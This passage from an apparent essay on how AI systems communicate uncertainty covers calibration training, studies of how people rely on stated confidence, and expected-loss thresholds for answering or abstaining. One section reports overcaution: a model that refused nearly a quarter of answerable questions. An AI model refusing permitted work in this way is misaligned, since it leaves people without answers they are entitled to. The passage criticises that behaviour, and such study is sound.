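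Jeffrey's point about the physician and the veterinarian still holds. No single cut-off suits everyone, and a probability loses less information than a verdict. But Douglas shows that the probability itself contains other people's judgments about which errors to risk, so reporting it can move only some of the responsibility to the user.

### Stating confidence instead of abstaining

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, turned something close to Jeffrey's position into a training method. They object to abstention as well as to confident error, because "I don't know" gives the user neither the plausible answers nor their probabilities. They define a model as linguistically calibrated if readers can make calibrated forecasts from its text. Readers can then apply their own loss functions to those forecasts.

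Suppose a report gives condition A a 60% chance, B 30% and C 10%, and the doctor can treat only one. Leaving B untreated has a loss of 10, and leaving A or C untreated has a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1 if the doctor treats A, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7 if the doctor treats B. The doctor should therefore treat B, although A is twice as likely. The doctor could not have worked this out from a report that said only "A" or "I don't know".

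They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, Llama wrote many paragraphs on each topic, and a stronger model merged them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly. In the second stage, a simulated reader used Llama's paragraph to answer a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

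The trained model led readers to better-calibrated forecasts than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and its accuracy was similar or better. This held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on scientific and biomedical questions. Its calibration was comparable to that of GPT-4, which has far more factual knowledge. A model with limited knowledge can therefore still be useful to someone with a lot at stake, provided it accurately conveys how likely its answers are to be right.

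*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reviews later projects that have tried other training signals. Some of these projects aim to make a model's words match its actual uncertainty.

### How people act on stated confidence

Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. Their experiment therefore shows that the text conveys usable probabilities, but not that people would make good decisions with them.

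Small changes in wording can affect what people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

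People clearly respond to such phrases, but few writers would expect "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" to be 32 points apart. A plain "I would answer it's" got 68%, so people still trust a model a good deal when it expresses no particular confidence.

Showing uncertainty with numbers or graphics doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, some saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a control group saw none of these.

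Shading the words made people agree with the model more. The other two displays made them less confident in their own answers, and scores for each step also led them to do fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The study deliberately used ordinary uncertainty scores, which are often overconfident, so better ones might have helped. The drop in checking is still worrying, because a warning about uncertainty is supposed to prompt people to check.

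Earlier studies suggest the same. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases that were hard for the system. It also reports that hedging lowered acceptance without raising accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

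Jeffrey assumed that a physician and a veterinarian could combine a probability with the stakes of their own decisions. These experiments suggest that many people can't do this without help, but they don't show that abstention would serve those people better.

### One question from a student and a nurse

Suppose a model is 93% sure of a drug dose. A student revising for an exam has L = 1 and should get the answer. A nurse about to give the drug has L = 99 and shouldn't rely on it without checking. If 95% of the people who ask are students, the average L is 5.9 and the confidence threshold for answering is about 0.86, so a model that can't tell them apart should answer. When it does, the student gains 0.86 on average and the nurse loses 6.0. Setting the threshold for the nurse would deny the answer to 19 students for every nurse it protects.

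Stating "93%, check before giving" serves both, if the nurse checks. If the nurse ignores it, the result is the same as if the model had given only the answer, and if it makes the nurse feel that checking is unnecessary, the result could be worse. The nurse's experience probably affects how they respond. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were least sure of their own answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were most sure. A newly qualified nurse may therefore be most likely to accept a wrong dose.

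The model can also ask the user what the answer is for. Small models have learned to detect when a simple decision task doesn't specify how bad an error would be, and the answer to one short question would often show which threshold applies. But asking every time would be tiresome, and people can misstate their purpose. Asking makes most sense when the reply would change the decision, as it does at 93% confidence but wouldn't at 99.9%.

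### When somebody else bears the harm

Leaving the decision to the user works badly when a mistake mostly harms someone else. Suppose a false accusation harms the user as much as a correct answer would help them, and harms the person accused 20 times as much. The threshold is 0.5 if only the harm to the user counts, but about 0.95 if both harms count, because L rises from 1 to 21.

Even reporting a probability may not be neutral. In the question about the two women in the bar, saying "there is a small chance that it was her" would attach the suggestion to a named person without evidence. Douglas's argument from responsibility is strongest in such cases, because the speaker can foresee a harm that the listener has little reason to avoid. So a developer has good reason to set a minimum penalty that users can't lower.

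A model has much less reason to overrule the user when only the user is affected. Somebody who asks for a best guess in a pub quiz has in effect set L to 0, and refusing withholds something they want. Needless refusal is common enough to matter. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the highest UtilityAUC, refused nearly a quarter of the answerable questions, including the one about the definition of hearsay. Somebody who needs that definition then has to look elsewhere and may find a worse source.

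Developers' published guidance can leave the cost of an error mostly unspecified. Kalai and colleagues noted in April 2026 that OpenAI had specified only a vague ranking, with a correct answer better than no answer and no answer better than a wrong one. Any penalty above 0 for a wrong answer satisfies that ranking, so it is compatible with a confidence threshold of 1% or 99%. They also call the true utility of a response context-specific and subjective, which is why they want test questions to state the scoring rule, but a person describing a symptom won't state one.

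The ranking can also be wrong. For the message about chest pain, a warning is better than silence even if the warning is probably mistaken. The model should tell the person to get help now, and can give the probability afterwards. Reporting only a 30% chance of an emergency would leave a frightened person to work out what to do.
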